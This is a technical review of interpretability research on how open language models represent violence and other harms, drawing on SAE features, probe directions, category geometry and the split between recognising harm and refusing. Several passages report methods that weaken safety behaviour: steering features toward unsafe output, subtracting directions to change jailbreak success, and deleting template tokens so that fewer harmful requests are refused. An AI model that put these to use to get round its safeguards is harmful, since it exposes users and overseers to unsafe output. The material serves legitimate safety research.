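Researchers can look up violence features in open models on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish SAEs and the labels of their features. One SAE there has 131,072 features and takes as input the residual stream after layer 7 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page, Andy Arditi released it in September 2025 as part of a set for a project on misaligned personas.

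Features 58751 and 5781 in this SAE, both on Neuronpedia, have the label "violence", written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Feature 58751 is active on 0.049% of tokens, or about one in 2,000, while feature 5781 is active on 0.094%, almost twice as many.

Neuronpedia also lists the output tokens that each feature's direction would promote most if it were applied directly to the model's output. For feature 58751 these include "hepatitis", "passport" and "recruits", and for feature 5781 they include "intimidated" and ".annotations". The effects are tiny and most of the tokens are unrelated to violence. This is unsurprising because the features are at layer 7 of 32, so most of the model still has to process the direction before it affects the output.

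The labels and frequencies don't explain how the two features differ. One might be active on the word "violence" and the other on descriptions of fights, or one might be active on a subset of the other's texts. To find out, a researcher could compare their activations on matched prompts, compute the cosine between their decoder directions and ablate each in turn. Until someone does this, it would be premature to count them as two representations of violence or to treat them as duplicates.

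Labels also vary with the model that writes them. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled one feature in GPT-2 Small "terms related to various forms of violence", which suggests that the feature responds to vocabulary. GPT-4o mini labeled the same feature "instances and discussions of violence", which suggests that it responds to subject matter.

SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, also contain violence features. Neuronpedia labels one at layer 6 "instances of violence and coercion". According to its other labels, a layer 8 feature concerns the condemnation of sexual assault and violence, which is close to the opposite of a request for help committing them. A layer 9 feature covers terms for violence and crime, and a layer 19 feature covers violence in the media and its consequences. If these labels are right, the model had features for violence before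 any safety finetuning. Adding up these features would be misleading, because each comes from a separately trained SAE and several may detect the same information as it passes through the layers.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Even at a single layer, the number of features for a concept depends on the size of the SAE. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides one feature of a smaller SAE into several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. A violence feature could likewise split into features for assault, murder and war.

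Larger SAEs also find concepts that smaller ones miss. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features. An SAE may therefore have no feature for a rare method of violence even though the model represents it, perhaps through a combination of more common features.

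Splitting is fairly harmless if a researcher can find all the parts. Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named it in *A is for Absorption*. In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some of the texts it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role there.

The two-dimensional example shows why training favours this. Suppose the violence feature keeps its decoder direction of (1, 0), but its encoder direction becomes (1, −1). Its strength is still 1 on the fist fight, but on the stabbing it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature does not activate. If the stabbing feature's decoder direction also changes to (1, 1), that feature supplies the general violence part as well, and the SAE still reconstructs both texts exactly. The stabbing text now uses one feature with a direction of length √2 instead of two with directions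 of length 1, so its loss falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data and found the same pattern. When the four underlying features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared for that pair but not for the other two features.

They then studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, which has a clear right answer. One SAE had a feature for words starting with S that did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small component along the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's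 direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore carrying first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature should have carried.

Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider SAEs and SAEs with fewer active features had more absorption, so using a bigger SAE does not solve the problem.

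Chanin and colleagues did not test harm features, and first letters are far simpler than harms. But stabbing implies violence just as "short" implies starting with S, so training favors absorption there too. If absorption kept a violence feature from firing on stabbings, ablating the feature would change nothing when the model read about a stabbing. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of violence there. Absorption also affects comparisons between features. In the example, the two decoder directions started at right angles and ended with a cosine of 0.71.

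### Safe-SAIL

If the number of harm features depends on the SAE, anyone who wants a detailed map of harms has to choose the SAE accordingly. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a method for making this choice and applied it to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model than most in the research on harm directions. Their map covers pornography, politics, violence and terror. It contains 1,758 features from five layers, each with a written explanation, and 309 of them concern pornography.

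Explaining every feature of every candidate SAE would be too expensive, so they first estimate how many useful features each one will have. They start from 10,000 prompts or passages about the four subjects. For each, a language model writes a version that leaves out the harmful concept and changes as little else as possible. The score of a feature is the share of pairs in which it is active on the original but not on the rewritten version:

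score = (pairs where the feature is active only on the original) / (all pairs)

They compare SAEs by the number of features that score above 0.25 and by the average score over all features.

The quality of the pairs limits what this score can measure. One original in the violence set is a news report in which a man stabs two massage workers, takes a hostage and dies when police shoot him. In the rewritten version, he has a "physical altercation" with the workers, still takes a hostage, and is injured by the police. Both texts are violent, so a feature for violence in general would be active on both and get no credit, while a feature for stabbing or killing would get full credit. The violence set also includes insults, so it does not match CatQA's physical harm category.

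After choosing an SAE, Weng and colleagues keep its features that have a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. For example, a feature that is active on 30 of 100 originals and 6 of the rewritten versions has a precision of 30/36, or 0.83, and a recall of 0.30. They set the recall threshold low because a feature for one narrow kind of harm should be inactive on most other kinds.

The comparison covers six SAEs at layer 17, each with 20,480 features. Five take the output of the multilayer perceptron as input, and one takes the residual stream. The label score in this table is the correlation between a feature's real activations and the activations a language model predicts from the feature's written explanation.

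| Where the SAE reads | Features kept per token (k) | Rise in next-token loss | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron output | 20 | 0.124 | 366 | 0.37 |
| Perceptron output | 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 1.095 | 505 | 0.34 |
| Perceptron output | 500 | 0.048 | 775 | 0.31 |
| Perceptron output | 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 | 0.38 |
| Perceptron output | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 | – |

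The model and layer are the same in every row, but the number of safety features ranges from 0 to 1,160. The SAE that reproduced the activations best, with k = 2,000, had no safety features that passed the filter, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to finding harm features. Weng and colleagues prefer k = 200 because it gives the most features and the finest distinctions, but this setting also has the lowest average label score, so some of the extra detail has less reliable explanations.

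Their score, which takes little compute, ranked the six SAEs in nearly the same order as the final feature counts. Some of that agreement may arise because the score and the filter both depend on how differently features respond to the two halves of such pairs. The researchers trained the SAEs on questions and answers about the four subjects, whereas most public SAEs are trained on general text. Templeton and colleagues' results suggest, but don't establish, that a concept's frequency in an SAE's training data determines whether it gets a feature. If so, this choice of data alone would produce many more harm features.

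Language models write the explanations. Weng and colleagues consider a feature interpretable when its explanation has a label score above 0.2. Among explanations from DeepSeek-R1, 80% scored above that level, compared with 72% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% from QwQ-32B.

To score an explanation, a language model normally predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and had the model predict only whether the feature was active in each. This cut the number of tokens the model generated by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token scores. They describe this as a 55% cut in the cost of interpretation, but that figure covers only scoring, not training the SAEs or writing the explanations.

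Their detailed case studies concern sexual content rather than violence. In one, they asked the model about the purpose of 20 real pornographic websites, 20 invented ones with similar addresses and 20 ordinary ones. A feature at layer 26 was active mainly on the real sites, while two at layer 17 responded to the form of the address. The layer 26 feature therefore seems to represent what the model knows about a site, which could not be discovered by counting words in the address. In another, they traced a chain of features from words such as "child" and "sell", through a feature for sexual exploitation, to a refusal. These case studies show which features are active when the model gives an answer, but don't establish that the features cause it.

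### Do SAE features beat simple probes?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features may help researchers find distinctions they hadn't thought of. For detecting a known concept, a linear probe takes much less compute and has usually done at least as well. Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE feature identified the first letters of words as well as a probe trained on the same model's activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a far broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball, and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic probe on those features alone. They compared this probe with methods that used the raw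 activations, including an ordinary logistic probe and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who uses validation data to pick one method for each task, and asked whether having SAE probes among the options improved the final test results. They did this because comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would favor whichever type had more attempts. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options lowered average test performance slightly.

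Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples and with very unequal classes, and they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression when up to half of the labels were wrong. They tested these conditions because a probe built from a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise, so SAEs should help most when data are poor.

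SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data, a situation in which many harm probes failed. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as ones in another language, ordinary logistic regression generally transferred better. One SAE probe for mentions of living rooms used an unrelated feature for materials in scientific experiments. For this task and one other, keeping only the most relevant feature improved transfer, which suggests that SAE probes can learn shortcuts too. Researchers can spot irrelevant features by reading an SAE's labels, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws in datasets.

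These results mostly concern everyday concepts rather than harm, and they provide little evidence about uses other than classification. Kantamneni and colleagues cite cases where SAEs helped, including one in which researchers used SAE features to find and remove bias from a classifier. They also cite a failure more relevant to safety, in which fixing the values of SAE features removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than simpler methods did.

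The evidence is more favourable to SAEs for steering, though the tests are small. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered Claude successfully and built a difference-in-means direction for each concept from only one or two positive and negative examples. The direction steered equally well for two concepts and didn't work for the other five. This comparison favours SAEs because it includes only concepts whose SAE feature already worked, and a probe with hundreds of examples might have done much better.

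In a later comparison, Weng and colleagues raised one pornography feature in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted unsafe answers. They used MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, to measure how much each intervention damaged the model.

| Intervention | Unsafe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero | 22.0% | 49.8% |
| System prompt | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Probe | 34.6% | 24.9% |
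| SAE feature, strength 30 | 29.2% | 41.3% |
| SAE feature, strength 40 | 42.9% | 37.0% |
| SAE feature, strength 50 | 73.8% | 27.9% |

At strength 40, the SAE feature produced more unsafe answers than the probe and did less damage. Weng and colleagues argue that degraded output doesn't explain the rise in unsafe answers at strength 50, because the text remained fluent. But at that strength MMLU accuracy had fallen almost to the 25% expected from guessing, so steering had damaged the model's general abilities as well as its restraint about sexual content. A plain system prompt produced unsafe answers at nearly the same rate as the probe, with hardly any loss of accuracy. A profanity feature did better. At strength 50, it produced unsafe answers to 84% of abusive English prompts, compared with 77% for a system prompt, and preserved more of the model's accuracy.

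## How the representations of different harms relate to each other

The number of harm features in a sparse autoencoder depends on its size and training data, so counting them can't show whether a model recognises harm through one representation or several. Directions computed from labeled prompts are better evidence. The main studies that use these directions all cover open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they reach different conclusions about how much the representations of different harms have in common. Much of the difference seems to come from which harmless prompts the studies used and what they measured.

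### Shared and specific parts

Suppose every category's harm direction is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a part of length 4 that belongs to that category alone, with all these parts at right angles. If the first axis is the shared part, assault might be (3, 4, 0) and fraud (3, 0, 4). Each vector has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5 and their dot product is 9, so:

cos(assault, fraud) = 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36

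The cosine here is 9/25, or 0.36, which is the fraction of each direction's squared length that the two directions share. This is far above what we would expect from two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but nearly two thirds of each direction's squared length is still specific to its category of harm. Based on the cosine alone, someone could accurately report either that the two harms overlap strongly or that they mostly differ.

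Averaging over many categories preserves the shared part and mostly cancels the specific parts. With 11 such categories, the shared part keeps its length of 3, while the specific parts average to a length of 4/√11, or about 1.2. The average has a length of about 3.2 and a cosine of 0.65 with each category.

### Effective rank

With 55 kinds of harm there are 1,485 pairwise cosines, so researchers often summarise them in one number. Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular axes for a group of vectors. The first axis accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as any single axis can, the second for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If σ₁², σ₂², … are the amounts along each axis, the effective rank at a level τ is the smallest m for which:

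(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

An effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95 means a single axis accounts for at least 95% of the total. For 55 vectors of equal length with the same cosine c between every pair, the first axis accounts for (1 + 54c)/55 of the total and the other 54 axes divide the rest equally. The table follows from that formula.

| Cosine between every pair | Share of the first axis | Effective rank at 95% |
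|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 53 |
| 0.36 | 37% | 51 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 49 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 42 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1 |

Effective rank hardly changes as the cosine between directions rises from 0 to 0.6, then drops from 28 to 1 between 0.90 and 0.95. Real directions also form clusters, which lowers the rank. Even so, a rank of 1 at this level is a strong claim, because it requires the directions to nearly coincide.

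### Fifty-five probes that nearly coincide

Shah and colleagues used 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B to read what the attention part of each layer adds to the residual stream. They reported that the probes' weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 at the 95% level in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors were about equally long, their mean pairwise cosine was near 0.95. The result for Qwen2 7B was similar but weaker, with the rank falling to 1 only at levels below 95%.

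By this measure, the model has one direction for racial hate, weapon making and tax planning, but the probes' training data could have produced this result. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. The harmless prompts were apparently the same for every subcategory. An average over 10 prompts is a noisy estimate, and any error in the harmless average would be shared by all 55 directions, which could make unrelated harms look alike.

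A difference in means shows how large the effect can be. It is a reasonable stand-in for these probes, since a logistic probe that starts from zero weights takes its first training step in that direction when the two classes are balanced. Let S be the squared length of the real difference that all the categories share, O the squared length of the part specific to one category, and E the expected squared error in an average of 10 prompts. Each direction contains the error of its own harmful set and the error of the common harmless set, so two directions have a cosine of roughly:

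(S + E) / (S + O + 2E)

If the harmful and harmless prompts didn't differ at all, S and O would be zero and the cosine would still be 0.5. More error moves the cosine closer to 0.5, from above or below, but never past it. For the worked vectors, where S is 9 and O is 16, an error of E = 25 raises the cosine from 0.36 to 0.45. Even with no category-specific part, S has to be 18 times as large as E for the cosine to reach 0.95. The small harmless set therefore can't explain the result by itself, and the 55 harmful sets must share some large, real difference from the Alpaca prompts.

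That difference may not be harm, since CatQA's questions also differ from Alpaca's instructions in wording and form. Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that the probes learned much of this difference in wording and form. They scored the words in 300 passages of web text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several probes. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

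They also grouped the 55 weight vectors by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings match and about 0 when they agree only by chance, averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072. So the small differences between the probes don't follow the human categories. If the probes had picked up much about the kind of harm, the probe for assault should at least have been closer to the one for weapon making than to the one for tax planning.

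After removing each first direction, Shah and colleagues trained a second set of probes, which had a mean accuracy of 0.87. These probes also resembled one another. In every layer, one axis accounted for at least 84% of their total squared length, which corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.84. The researchers take the second probes' accuracy as a sign that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is that differences in topic, wording and grammatical form each have their own direction.

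Ablating the first axis raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, and so did ablating all 55 directions. We would expect matching effects if the 55 directions were nearly one, but a change of two prompts is too small to show that they are. Subtracting the axis at higher strengths made many more of Llama's responses safe. It cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen2. Because singular value decomposition doesn't determine an axis's sign, these results don't establish whether the subtraction strengthened or weakened the model's harm signal.

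### Directions for eleven categories

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found much larger differences between categories. They computed a harm direction for each of CatQA's 11 categories in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had a mean cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other ten. If the directions for the other categories were built like the vectors in the worked example, about 60% of the squared length would be shared and 40% would be specific to each category.

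Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.6 is far below Shah and colleagues' 0.95, although both sets of harmful questions come from the same dataset. The studies used different models, parts of the layer and tokens, and any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Zhao and colleagues compared every harm category with the same harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest, so differences in form between questions and instructions probably inflated their cosines too. The harm-related overlap may therefore be below 0.6.

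They then tested whether the directions were interchangeable. They asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, a test they devised and Park and colleagues later adapted. They used instructions in the hate, harassment and violence category and subtracted a harm direction from the activations, so an effective direction should change the answer to "No". The figures are for whichever layer worked best.

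| Direction subtracted in Qwen2 7B | Instructions the model called harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The average direction worked much worse than the category's own direction, which is the clearest evidence in the study by Zhao and colleagues that category-specific parts matter. If there were one representation of harm, all four directions should have worked about equally well. The adult-content direction did work as well as the category's own, which they read as a sign that the model represents the two kinds of harm similarly.

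The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though, because in the main steering experiments they add each direction at its original length, and an average of partly different directions is shorter than the directions themselves. In the worked example its length is 3.2 instead of 5, so subtracting it would be a weaker intervention even if only the shared part mattered. Rescaling the average to the length of the category's own direction would show how much of the difference is due to length.

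Llama 2's category directions were also more similar to one another than those of Llama 3 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models distinguish harms more finely, but the three models also differ in developer and generation, so capability is only one of many possible explanations.

### What remains after removing general harm

Park and colleagues asked whether the category-specific component itself carries information about harm, or only about the subject. Their matched pairs remove much of the difference in form that affects the other two studies. For each of the 11 CatQA categories they used 100 pairs, 20 from every subcategory, and they took another 100 pairs from all the categories for the general harm direction. At each layer, they removed the general direction g from the category's direction v:

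r = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ, where ĝ = g / ‖g‖

If g points along the first axis, removing the component along g from the assault vector (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 4, 0). The remainder could represent harm specific to assault or assault as a topic.

To find out, they steered harmless Alpaca instructions with each component and counted how often the three models then judged them harmful. The components for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. For these last five categories, the specific component seems to represent mainly the subject of the request, while the general direction represents most of its harmfulness.

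The order of the categories was almost the same in every model. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Models compared | Ranking by effect on harm judgements | Ranking by effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Llama 3 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

A second set of 100 Alpaca instructions gave consistent results, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of harmless instructions. It may still depend on the matched pairs. The sample pair for hate contrasts mocking an ethnic group with celebrating it, and the one for malware contrasts deleting files with backing them up. Mockery and praise differ in tone as well as in harm, and a hostile tone might be enough to make an instruction seem harmful. The rankings from all three models would then agree because the models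 received similar pairs, not because they organise harm in the same way. A second, independently written set of pairs would test this.

The experiment also can't establish how large the category-specific components are, or how much of each category's harm signal they make up. Park and colleagues scaled every component to the length of the general direction before applying the steering strength. This makes the categories comparable, but it gives a component that is tiny in ordinary activations the same weight as a large one. The results still show what kind of information the components carry.

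They added a component to the activation at the last token of a harmless instruction, one layer at a time, with a length of 20, 40 or 60% of the activation's own length. The resulting rise in general harm at later layers was usually largest when they intervened in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the component's length.

Some of the rise could come from error in the general direction, which they estimated from only 100 pairs. If the estimate had a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, removing the estimate from (3, 4, 0) would leave a component with a cosine of about 0.07 with true general harm. A random direction would have none on average, so the random controls don't rule this out. But every category would keep some general harm in this way, so this error can't easily explain why the component for hate had a large effect on harm judgements and the one for fraud had almost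 none.

If the rise is real, two harms could have separate representations in earlier layers and a largely shared one in later layers, so a comparison at a single layer would show only one stage of this change.

### The same categories during training

Comparing harm categories during training can help separate what a model learns about harm from what is already in the words of the prompts. Maruyama and Pace did this for OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. The study is unreviewed, and the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text that a language model wrote or edited. The rejection was about the text, not the experiments, but it is another reason to treat the results as provisional.

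They used 39 copies of the model, from the untrained one to the final one, and seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset, with up to 1,000 training prompts per category. Each category's direction runs from the average layer-15 representation of the same set of Alpaca prompts to the average for that category's prompts. They also computed a general direction from a balanced mixture of the seven categories.

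Violence stayed close to the general harm direction throughout training. It formed a fairly tight cluster with non-violent crime, financial crime and a category for drugs and weapons. Discrimination and hate speech were further away, and privacy violation was the furthest. The categories never merged into one direction. Supervised finetuning brought privacy violation and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction, but the overall arrangement stayed the same.

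Violence may be close to the general direction partly because Maruyama and Pace built that direction by averaging over all seven categories. Four of the categories, including violence, resemble one another, so the average will lie near those four. If the set had included three categories about privacy and only one about violence, violence might have been the outlier.

More seriously, much of the arrangement already existed in the untrained model, where it must come from the prompts, for example because requests about violence and about drugs use similar words. The arrangement changed sharply in the first 1,000 training steps, and the cosines between categories changed most between the start and step 100,000, so the later pattern isn't just a copy of the original. But an untrained model is still the right baseline for any claim about how harms relate, and the other studies don't include one.

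The directions for the seven harm categories kept rotating, but their arrangement relative to each other stayed steady. Each category's direction was similar in nearby copies of the model and shifted most between stages of training. All seven shifted together, and the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points. Most of the movement therefore seems to be a change in the model's whole activation space, not something it learned about one kind of harm.

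To test whether the directions affect refusals, Maruyama and Pace added directions from six of the copies to the final model and counted how often it refused. Directions from the start of training produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onward had modest effects of the expected sign, and those from after finetuning had much stronger effects. So a usable harm direction appears during pretraining, but the directions for different categories are already similar before they reliably affect refusals.

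### A failed search for a toxicity direction

Researchers don't always find a usable direction for a kind of harm. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how models represent whether simple statements are true. They looked for concept cones, which are sets of directions that produce the same effect when mixed in any positive proportions. For truth, they found cones of up to five dimensions in the larger models they tested. They then tried the method on toxicity with ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

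The method needs a working direction to start from, and none was found. Ablating a difference in means between toxic and harmless statements ended the model's outright refusals, but the model still didn't produce toxic text. Ablating a direction computed from the activations of two different models made the output unintelligible.

This failure is weak evidence against a toxicity direction, because Yu and colleagues tested whether ablation would make the model write toxic statements, and a model could recognise toxicity along a direction that plays no part in writing it. They also found no meaningful cone for sentiment with the same method, although earlier researchers had represented sentiment with a single direction. The failure still shows that a large labeled dataset and a difference in means don't guarantee a direction that controls behaviour. It may also matter that ToxiGen contains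 statements while the other studies used requests, since a hateful remark and a request for help writing one could have different representations.

### Harms as a hierarchy

Assault is a kind of violence and violence is a kind of harm, so one might expect their directions to be nested in some way. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, developed a theory of such nesting, first published in 2024 by a different group from the one that studied category-specific harm. In their theory, the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular addition:

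v(mammal) = v(animal) + d, where d is perpendicular to v(animal)

Concepts at the same level of a hierarchy, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. A test of this theory used Google's Gemma model and 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

For harms, the theory gives the same structure as the worked example, with an extra level. Suppose all harms share a part of length 3, violent harms share a further part of length 2, and each harm has its own part of length √12, or about 3.5. Every vector still has a length of √(9 + 4 + 12) = 5. Assault and terrorism would have a cosine of (9 + 4)/25 = 0.52, while assault and fraud would still have a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36. A model with a distinct representation of violence should show this kind of gap even on prompts that don't share violent vocabulary.

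Researchers disagree about whether the original evidence supports the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including between concepts where they shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that a comparison with random vectors is less informative than it looks. In high dimensions, a random vector r is almost perpendicular to the vector m for "mammal", so the dot product of m − r with r is about −‖r‖². For vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of −0.71. The real pair of concepts gives a cosine near zero, but most of the contrast with the random pair arises simply because r has nonzero length.

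*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation of the hierarchy, which doesn't require exact right angles. It derives the hierarchy from how often words appear near each other in text. It predicts that the axes with the most variation separate broad groups and that later axes separate finer ones, and it finds this pattern in both older word embeddings and language models. On this account, the representations of assault and terrorism could be close merely because the same news reports mention both.

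The theory is also limited for harms because, according to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the original method works only on the model's output vocabulary and on single-token concepts. "Gender-based violence" is several tokens, and a model has to recognise a violent request in its middle layers, well before it chooses a word. The paper extends the method to intermediate layers and to multi-token names, such as that of a particular baseball player. Its examples are people and other entities, not harms, so nested harm directions remain a prediction.

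### What this means for violence

The category names make the results for violence easy to misread. CatQA's "hate, harassment and violence" category has the cosine of 0.6 in Zhao and colleagues' study and one of the two strongest specific components in Park and colleagues' study. But three of that category's five subcategories are mostly about speech. Assault and weapon making come under "physical harm", whose specific component had only a small effect on harm judgements. The category's strong result could therefore be mostly about hate.

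The OLMo study, which separates violence from hate speech, fits this reading. Violence was close to the general harm direction, and hate speech was further away. If most of what makes a violent request recognisably harmful lies along the general direction, removing that direction should leave mainly the topic, as it seems to have done for physical harm. Hate speech would still have a larger harm signal of its own after the removal. Privacy fits less well. It was the furthest from general harm in OLMo but had only a small effect in the other three models. This may be because the datasets define privacy differently.

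Detecting violence in unfamiliar text is another way to check how much its representation has in common with those of other harms. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a prompt's activations with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and applied it to violent passages from an OpenAI dataset for testing content moderation. The detector caught 80% of the passages using Llama 2's activations, but only 40% using Llama 3's and 37% using Qwen2's. They suggest that it worked better with Llama 2 because that model's harm directions are more alike, so examples of one harm help to detect another.

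The Llama 2 detector may flag more text of every kind, including safe text. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it classified only 35% of safe prompts as safe, compared with 84% for Llama 3 and 80% for Qwen2. Adding a few harmful examples from the moderation dataset, such as 50 sexual passages, raised detection of violence to between 83 and 88% in all three models. If sexual passages help to detect violent ones, the original difficulty in detecting violence probably came from the unfamiliar style of the text, which is mostly comments instead of requests. That difficulty would then be weak evidence on whether violence has a separate representation.

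For models of this size, the evidence favours a large shared harm component in violent requests over a direction specific to violence. The evidence is much weaker on whether assault, terrorism and weapon making share anything beyond what they share with fraud. Of the researchers covered here, only Shah and colleagues computed directions for such subcategories, and their probes depend too heavily on the contrast with Alpaca to answer this question. Matched pairs for each violent subcategory, with an untrained copy of the model as a baseline, would show whether cosines within violence are higher than those between violence and other harms.

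## Recognising harm and refusing are separate

A direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may represent either harm or the model's decision to refuse. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so averages over such prompts don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

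### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, which adds a few formatting tokens after the request. At both positions, the model can attend to the whole request.

Deleting the formatting tokens that follow the request reduced the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the models refused from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The requests were the same, so the models seem to compute part of the refusal while processing those tokens. However, the deletion also makes the format unfamiliar, which might weaken refusal for other reasons.

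Next, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts (μ₁) and of accepted harmless ones (μ₂), separately at each position and layer. They scored any other activation h by which average it resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

For example, cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 give a score of 0.2, which groups the prompt with the refused harmful ones. The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so the informative test is which average the exceptions are closer to.

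| Prompts | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | closer to refused harmful prompts | closer to accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refused | closer to accepted harmless prompts | closer to refused harmful prompts |

At the end of the request, activations therefore group mainly by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the template, mainly by whether the model refuses it. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

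The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest and included "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which Llama 3 declined to answer. Their activations were close to those for other harmless prompts, so the grouping of activations at the end of the request doesn't simply follow alarming words. It could still partly follow the style of each dataset, because other XSTest questions contributed to the harmless average.

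Punctuation is another possible shortcut. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed that punctuation before fitting any direction. Zhao and colleagues also used both datasets, and the last token of a request may be a full stop. But neither style nor punctuation explains why the harmless questions switch sides at the end of the template.

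### Two directions with a low cosine

Zhao and colleagues took their harm direction from the last token of the request. Their refusal direction was the difference in means between refused and accepted prompts at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new prompts had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused and −0.14 when it complied. A cosine of 0.1 is still several times what two random directions would typically give.

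The low cosine is weaker evidence of two concepts than it seems, because the choice of tokens can produce very different directions even when the labels don't change. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods of reading activations in four instruction-tuned models of about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same labels and layer. One method took the last token of the template, and the other took the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens of the prompt. The resulting directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29), yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91 or more, even on activations read by the other method.

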